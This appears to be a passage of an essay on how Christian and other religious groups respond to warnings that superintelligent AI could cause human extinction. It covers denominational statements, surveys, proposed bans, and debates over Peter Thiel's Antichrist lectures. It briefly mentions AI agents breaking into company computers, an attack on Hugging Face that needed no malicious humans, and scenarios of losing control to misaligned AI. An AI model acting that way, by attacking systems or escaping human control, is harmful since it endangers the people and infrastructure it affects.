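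In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that is stricter than the Statement. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, names no religious supporters. We can't assume the Statement's signers support the bill, because they asked for a ban that scientists and the public could one day lift.

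### What Southern Baptists have agreed

Leaders of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, began writing about AI early. The convention's public policy arm, the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in April 2019. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed it at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

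The full text, in the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, has twelve articles on subjects such as medicine, work, privacy and war. The signers ask for human oversight of lethal force and say nobody should ever hand governing authority to AI, however advanced. They don't mention superintelligence or extinction. The preamble refers to "existential questions", but these are about what human beings are, not whether they will survive.

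In the last article, the signers expect AI that "will far surpass many human abilities", a bold forecast in 2019. They do not fear it, because "nothing we create will be able to thwart his redemptive plan" or supplant humanity as God's image bearers. This is the appeal to providence again, and it gives less assurance than it may seem to, because a machine that killed everyone would still not be an image bearer. The signers could say that God's plan rules out such a disaster, but they would need to argue for it.

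Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the text before publication, praised it but found it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. That gap matters for extinction risk because Christians who believe that ambition and greed corrupt judgement have their own reason to distrust companies that say they can manage the danger.

The convention itself voted on AI in June 2023. Its resolution warns of "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and calls on government and industry leaders to develop and regulate AI with "the utmost care and discernment". It doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction either, and asks Baptists to approach AI with "eschatological hope rather than uncritical embrace or fearful rejection". Eschatology is teaching about the end of history, and the resolution closes by affirming that God will bring the world to its end in his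 own time. A Baptist could cite that line against the extinction warning, but the convention also called for regulation, so it evidently didn't think God's control made human precautions pointless.

Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (June 2026) advises ministers to check what AI tells them, protect their members' private information, reject plagiarism and never let a chatbot replace counselling. Like Leo's encyclical, it doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, although AI agents were already doing much of the work at AI companies when it was written. The omission is easier to defend in this narrower document, which was meant only to help churches use AI well.

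Southern Baptist documents don't cover everything people from that tradition think. Russell Moore, who led the ERLC in 2019, said then that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. He returned to the subject in *Christianity Today* in September 2026, with *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). The article discusses leading AI executives' admission that their systems are almost beyond human control, and the question in its summary is why no one cares. Unpleasant people can be right, as the title suggests, so disliking these executives isn't a good reason to dismiss their warning.

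### A signature and a vote

Kim signed the Statement on Superintelligence as an individual, so his signature does not commit the National Association of Evangelicals to a ban, even though his title appears beside his name. The association has made a much more modest request, asking Congress not to stop states from regulating AI. In November 2025, leaders from the association and other religious groups repeated that request in a letter with 43 signers. They cited risks to the dignity of work, human intellect and consent, according to MacKenzie in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*.

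A Southern Baptist resolution has more backing because messengers, the delegates churches send to the annual meeting, vote on the text. It doesn't bind local churches, which govern themselves, but the denomination's advocates can cite it. McWhorter (2023) reports in *SBC messengers adopt ‘historic’ resolution on the ethics of AI* that Brent Leatherwood, then president of the ERLC, said the 2023 resolution would become the cornerstone of the ERLC's work on AI. An ERLC lobbyist can tell a senator that Southern Baptists voted for careful regulation, but cannot use that vote to claim that they want a ban on superintelligence.

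The other two Southern Baptist texts have more backing than one leader's signature but less than a vote by convention messengers would give them. Individual leaders endorsed the 2019 principles. Lifeway invited pastors, professors and representatives of Southern Baptist bodies to a meeting in April 2026 for the Brentwood Statement, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). The presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries supported the statement, so it has weight among the people who train pastors, but messengers did not adopt it.

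An individual signature can be a better guide than a vote to what a religious leader believes. Someone signing alone can be specific, while a committee that needs thousands of messengers to agree will favour wording that few of them could oppose. Kim's signature is good evidence of Kim's own views, though it is weak evidence of evangelical opinion.

### Bringing AI safety to congregations

AI and Faith, an interfaith group of religious thinkers and technology professionals, is trying to help more clergy form a view on AI. In October 2025 it announced a joint programme with the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation (*IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, 2025). The partners planned lessons on how AI works and on its safety and ethics, with discussion guides, short videos and reading lists that pastors and imams could adapt. They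 also planned an online hub to show congregations how to take part in public consultations.

For the pilot year they chose non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The mosques matter because Muslims are largely missing from the public campaign over superintelligence. The announcement promises material on "safety", which can mean anything from manipulative chatbots to human extinction. The only danger it describes in any detail is AI's power to persuade and manipulate believers.

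The Future of Life Institute funds this programme and organised the Statement, and its representatives shared the 2025 letter to Trump with journalists. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 meeting in Washington where the team behind the institute's project on traditional religions brought clergy and computer scientists together to discuss *Magnifica Humanitas*. Since one organisation with a firm view has helped to produce several of these religious initiatives, we shouldn't treat each new one as an independent judgement that superintelligence is dangerous. None of this suggests that Moore or Kim was insincere.

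When churches set their own agenda on AI, they tend to discuss topics other than extinction. In late August 2026, members of four mainline Protestant denominations, which together have 12 million members, held an AI summit in Nashville. Deseret News (2026) reports that they discussed what happens to spiritual growth when people hand prayer, study and sermon writing to a machine. One Lutheran speaker praised "holy inefficiency", the slow struggle through which God forms people. Chow (2025) likewise found in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that Christian leaders lobbied mostly about children, work and the power of states to pass their own AI laws.

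### What believers tell pollsters

Two Christian research firms, Lifeway Research and Barna, have surveyed American believers about AI. The main figures come from Lifeway's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and its companion report, *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and from Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*.

| Survey | Sample and date | Question | Result |
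|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeway Research, churchgoers | 1,200 US Protestants who attend at least monthly; online, 2–7 September 2025 | Agree or disagree: "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity" | 61% agree, 28% disagree, 11% not sure |
| Lifeway Research, pastors | 1,003 US Protestant pastors; phone, 2–24 September 2025 | Which listed concerns they have about using AI tools for ministry | Errors 84%, unreliable sources 81%, bias 76% |
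| Barna, adults | 1,514 US adults; online, November 2025 | Whether AI is a threat | 57% of practising Christians say yes, the same as the national figure |
| Barna, pastors | 442 US Protestant pastors; online, December 2025 | Whether AI is a threat | 72% say yes |

None of these surveys included a question about extinction. Lifeway asked churchgoers about Christianity and pastors about their ministry, so a pastor worried about superintelligence had no way to say so. Barna's question is broader, but people who call AI a threat may be thinking of their jobs, their children or their faith. Many of them can't see AI as purely harmful, since 66% of practising Christians also told Barna that it is improving their lives.

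When Barna asked practising Christians about more specific worries, it asked only about religious ones. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* reports that 83% worry about AI misinterpreting scripture and 72% about it replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders. These are serious concerns for a church, but someone could reasonably hold them while believing that AI could never kill anyone.

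One Lifeway result bears indirectly on providence. Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs, who strongly affirm the Bible's authority and salvation through Christ alone, were more likely than others to be concerned about AI's influence on Christianity (67% to 55%). If firm faith made people relaxed about technology, we would expect the opposite. Firm faith could still make them relaxed about extinction, because someone can believe that God will preserve humanity without believing that he will protect every church from bad teaching.

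Churchgoers are divided over whether they want sermons on AI. In a Lifeway survey, 42% said they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, and 43% said they would not. Adults under 50 were much more interested than those over 65.

In a national poll that it released with the Statement, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Institute, reports that this figure combines the 30% of adults who said people should never develop superhuman AI with the 34% who said they should do so only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable. Nearly a third of the public therefore favours a stricter position than the Statement's. A majority also called extinction and loss of control a "very good reason" not to build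 superintelligence.

An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, especially the group's own description of the results. Only 5% of respondents supported the current unregulated development, which the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, described as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". People who don't support unregulated development don't necessarily oppose superintelligence, so the 64% figure is the fairer measure of support for restrictions.

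The Institute's announcement doesn't break the results down by religion. Practising Christians are as likely as the average American to call AI a threat, so they may also share other Americans' views on superintelligence, but this is a guess because no pollster has asked them.

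## Why do other religious voices reject or recast the warning?

Most Christians who criticise the extinction warning still think AI is dangerous. Some doubt that it could kill everyone, or distrust the people who say so. Others believe the warning distracts from a spiritual or political danger they consider worse.

### Who gains from the warning?

In September 2026, days after Amodei called for a slowdown, the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now asked Christian scientists whether AI could end humanity. In *AI takeover*, Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, says he is "a little cynical" about AI companies suddenly urging caution just as their investments and proposed share prices look shaky. He adds that people outside the companies had called for caution for years. He still thinks AI "potentially endangers much".

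Warning that a product might end the world could help a company by making the product sound powerful, and therefore valuable. It could also lead to strict rules, which could burden smaller rivals more than large firms. But Merrifield's remark about outsiders weakens his suspicion, because it means the case for caution does not depend on the companies' word. According to the same newspaper, 70 British MPs and peers from several parties, who have no AI model to sell, want an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence.

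Self-interest also gives a firm that has raised billions to build AI good reason to play down the dangers, and Hubinger's warning is unlikely to reassure investors. Pope Leo also rejected the "fake news" charge. Merrifield's suspicion is a good reason to let outsiders check what the companies say, but it doesn't show that the companies are wrong.

John Wyatt, a research scientist in the AI Christian Partnership, objects to the prediction itself. He told Evangelicals Now that human extinction "seems overblown", but that he has "little doubt" AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially when malicious people control them. He accepts much of Amodei's scenario but doubts that it ends in extinction. His doubt is reasonable, but "overblown" is vague. A bishop who puts the risk at 1% might call Hubinger's 10% overblown and still have a very large danger to consider. The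 attack on Hugging Face also showed that damage to computer systems doesn't require malicious people.

### Watts on materialism and electricity

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, told the newspaper that belief in inevitable superintelligence is "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". Materialism is the view that the mind consists only of physical processes. If that is true, engineers who build enough of the right machinery should eventually reproduce human thought and then improve on it, but they may never succeed if the mind depends partly on an immaterial soul.

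The Vatican rejects a similar view of the mind in *Antiqua et Nova*. It criticises the presumption that mental activity can be broken down into digital steps that machines can copy (paragraph 10), and describes AI's computational abilities as "only a fraction" of what the human mind can do (paragraph 32).

But the extinction warning requires only that superintelligence is possible. People who want to prohibit it evidently agree with Watts that it isn't inevitable. To show that it is impossible, he would also need to claim that some ability a machine needs to overpower people, such as planning or scientific discovery, depends on a soul. Someone who believes in the soul can still deny that, because what a machine can do is a separate matter from whether it has an inner life.

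Watts also argues that superintelligence could completely replace humanity "only by means of robotic machines", which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. This constraint is real, because an AI that killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations would soon stop working too. A capable system would therefore have a reason to keep some people alive for a while.

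AI wouldn't have to replace people to kill them, though. Amodei also worries about AI-assisted biological weapons, and a disease can spread without robots. The world supported far fewer people before electricity than it does today. Watts expects rival groups of superintelligent machines to destroy one another, but their fighting could kill people too, since it would take place on Earth.

### An idol that can speak

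*Antiqua et Nova* also describes a danger that would remain even if AI never physically harmed anyone. In paragraph 105, the Vatican calls it idolatry to substitute "an artifact of human making" for God. It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which "have mouths but do not speak", because AI can speak, or at least seems to. The Vatican argues that because people make AI from their own writing and labour, those who worship it are really worshipping humanity and become enslaved to their own work.

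On this view, misplaced trust in a machine is harmful whatever the machine does. A believer could conclude that extinction is the lesser danger, since Jesus told his disciples not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul. A priest who can give only one sermon on AI might reasonably preach against idolatry rather than about extinction.

But misplaced trust could also make extinction more likely. The Vatican warns against treating AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which to share "existence and responsibilities". People who saw AI that way would let it make important decisions and stop checking them, so they could lose control without any machine seizing it. The Jewish and Christian leaders who signed the joint statement in Rome in October 2025 combined the two concerns.

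The comparison with idols is misleading in one respect. Biblical writers mock idols for being powerless, whereas AI agents can break into a company's computers. Jeremiah tells the people not to fear idols, because they can do neither harm nor good, and in paragraph 106 the Vatican quotes the Book of Wisdom's description of an idol as "dead". Someone who thinks of AI only as an idol will focus on the people who worship it and may overlook what the AI itself is doing.

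Two ministers who spoke to Evangelicals Now preferred the story of the Tower of Babel. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist at Durham University, said that people since Babel have used technology to seek "fame and fortune" and security outside God. Mike Jackson, a Baptist, saw a similar overreach in AI, but found hope in the story because it recalls "God's continuing plans for humanity". In Genesis, God stops the builders before they finish, and nobody dies. Christians can take the story as a reason to stop building or to expect that God will step in.

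### Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears what people will accept to avoid a catastrophe. He has made this argument in private lectures on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian tradition who deceives and rules the world before Christ returns. He gave four in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. According to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), he took the series to Paris in January 2026, to Rome in March and to Nashville from 28 September. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) reports that the last two Nashville lectures were on 12 and 19 October.

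Smiley (2026) reports in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that the organisers in Nashville banned recording and that guards took notebooks and Bibles from the audience on the first night. Most of what the public knows comes from leaked recordings, people who attended, and two essays Thiel wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine *First Things*.

Thiel doesn't deny that technology could destroy humanity. In an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, which Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, he said that one-world governance is people's "default political solution" to existential risks. He argues that frightened people would accept a worldwide authority strong enough to stop dangerous science. Nobody could flee it or oppose it from outside, and the Antichrist could use it to take over the world. Thiel finds the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", in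 Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

He also thinks that restricting technology would do harm before any tyrant arrived. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reconstructs his reasoning. Stagnation leads to conflict because people compete over a limited pool of resources, and AI appears to be the only source of technological growth in the near future, so society should accept more risk from new technology in exchange for growth.

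This reasoning explains why Thiel attacks people who warn about AI. In the second San Francisco lecture, he called the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026) reports that Thiel considers such people naive rather than evil, because they would build the treaties and agencies that a tyrant could later use.

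In June 2026 Peter Thiel also criticized Pope Leo. He argued in Aspen, according to the National Catholic Reporter, that *Magnifica Humanitas* would slow only the American side of the AI race, so that Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists". In Nashville he accused Leo and Barack Obama of exploiting AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular.

Thiel has a financial interest of his own. Lichtenberg describes him as an early backer of dozens of AI companies and says that Palantir's business depends on light oversight, so Thiel could profit if governments took his advice. This doesn't refute his argument, just as shaky share prices don't refute Amodei's.

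### How theologians answer Thiel

In the lectures, Thiel treats the choice between one world government and none as "antichrist or Armageddon". The theologian Douglas Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, replies that the Bible offers no such choice, because "Armageddon is Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate". Thiel and Wolfe say that Christians should refuse both and hope that new technologies provide a way out. Farrow agrees that fear of innovation isn't the answer, but asks why anyone should trust technology entrepreneurs to have the prudence that innovation requires.

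In *Peter Thiel's Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, Jay Michaelson, a writer on religion, disputes Thiel's reading of Paul. He points out that in Paul's letter, people say "peace and safety" just before destruction surprises them, while the faithful stay alert. Someone who warns of disaster is therefore closer to Paul's faithful than to the Antichrist. Thiel could answer that Paul's words might describe the contented citizens of a future world government. Even then, the slogan would suit people who believe the danger has passed, not someone like Yudkowsky who warns of it.

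The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Rome*, is more sympathetic. He agrees that a peace can conceal injustice and that technology could become an instrument of total control. But he argues that Thiel's remedies, which include faster technological development, deregulation and competition among powers, make the outcome Thiel fears more likely. Thiel invests in AI and helps build the surveillance systems that a totalitarian government would want. In a lecture quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, Thiel half concedes this, saying that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted". If a tyrant could use superintelligence to rule the world, a Christian who fears the Antichrist has another reason not to build it.

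Another reply draws on the Catholic thinker René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford. Girard held that societies keep the peace by turning on a scapegoat, and that the death of the innocent Jesus exposes this practice. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) argues that Thiel mainly took up a different idea of Girard's, that people want things because others want them and so become rivals. Daniel Rober, who chairs Catholic studies at Sacred Heart University, told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel's ideas come across as "scapegoating of the left". If Rober is right, Thiel is engaging in the practice that Girard thought Christianity had exposed.

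Thiel also claims support from Pope Benedict XVI. In his July 2026 essay, which Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces at length, he argues that Benedict believed he was living at the end of time. He cites a letter in which Benedict wrote that the power of the Antichrist was spreading. But in his 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict called for a "true world political authority", limited by law, to help with matters such as disarmament and the environment. Benedict evidently did not think such an authority must belong to the Antichrist.

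Thiel's concern about power is still worth taking seriously. To enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence, officials would probably have to inspect data centres and pressure governments that refused to cooperate, and they could abuse those powers. But countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty for decades without merging into a single state. The danger of abuse is a stronger reason to keep the inspectors' powers narrow and let countries withdraw or appeal than to leave AI unregulated. Lichtenberg adds that if everyone who proposes a rule serves the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is good.

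### Kingsnorth and the Machine

Thiel wants Christians to welcome new technology, but the English writer Paul Kingsnorth wants them to refuse much of it. Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner who joined the Orthodox Church in 2021, published *Against the Machine: On the Unmaking of Humanity* in 2025. By "the Machine" he means the combination of technology, money and state power that uproots people from their places and traditions and treats every natural limit as a problem to solve. He sees AI as its latest stage. His essay "Against the Machine", in the Christian magazine *Touchstone*, is subtitled "On Refusing the Temptation to Make & Be Gods".

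Kingsnorth argues that people need limits to remain human, and that technology is never neutral, because it carries the values of the culture that made it. He believes that a society that stops worshipping God will worship something else, so he takes engineers seriously when they talk about building a god. The Vatican regards an idol as lifeless, but Kingsnorth suggests that a real spiritual power may be at work through AI, and that AI's makers may be helping to bring that power into the world without knowing it.

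Kingsnorth recasts the danger without dismissing it. He fears that people could lose their humanity even if everyone survives. In his view, a superintelligence that did exactly what its makers intended might even make matters worse, because more people would welcome it. The danger he fears would therefore remain even if safety researchers solved misalignment, the problem that worries them.

He asks believers to practise *askesis*, the Greek word for the self-discipline of monks and athletes. In its milder form, people stay in modern society but set firm limits, such as refusing to own a smartphone or use AI. In its stricter form, they withdraw from digital technology as far as they can. He recommends replacing it with attachment to the past, people, a particular place and prayer.

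Many Christians will doubt that a spirit is at work in AI, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question, but the argument about limits doesn't depend on the answer. A more practical objection is that a family without smartphones does nothing to slow down an AI company, and a misaligned superintelligence would kill people who had refused AI along with everyone else. Kingsnorth's defenders could answer that laws depend on what people value. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban until the public accepts the technology, and people who have given up AI at home are unlikely to accept it.

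### AI in end-times preaching

Some churchgoers hear a blunter form of the spiritual warning. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation and warned his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". Its members had been asking him about AI. He said their anxiety about it was greater than any he had heard in roughly 50 years of preaching, including worries about war and the economy.

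Preachers can easily apply chapter 13 of Revelation to AI. In it, an image of a beast gains the power to speak, and the Vatican also cites that verse in its passage on idolatry. Nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark, which Thiel connects with governments' surveillance of money. But the beast needs living people to rule, so a preacher who finds AI in this chapter is warning mainly about deception and tyranny. The sermon may leave hearers no more worried about extinction than before.

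Reading the warning as prophecy may also encourage believers to wait. Hutchinson told Higgins that when more people predict doom, his listeners conclude that "the preacher must have been right". They can take a researcher's warning as evidence that prophecy is coming true, and may see no point in trying to prevent what God has foretold. People who expect to escape also have less reason to demand safer AI. In an essay published by USC Dornsife, a writer who knew the end-times teaching of the Cold War recalls its "strange comfort", the idea that the faithful few might escape.

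Other hearers may act, because Revelation's account of the faithful who die rather than accept the mark could inspire the kind of refusal that Kingsnorth recommends. Higgins also quotes the view that churches are good at giving people "a vehicle for advocating" for the common good, and he sees religious anxiety as a political risk for AI companies.

Preachers can influence how their hearers respond. In his second letter to the Thessalonians, one of Thiel's main sources on the Antichrist, Paul rebukes believers who had stopped working, perhaps because they thought the end was near, and tells them to go back to work.
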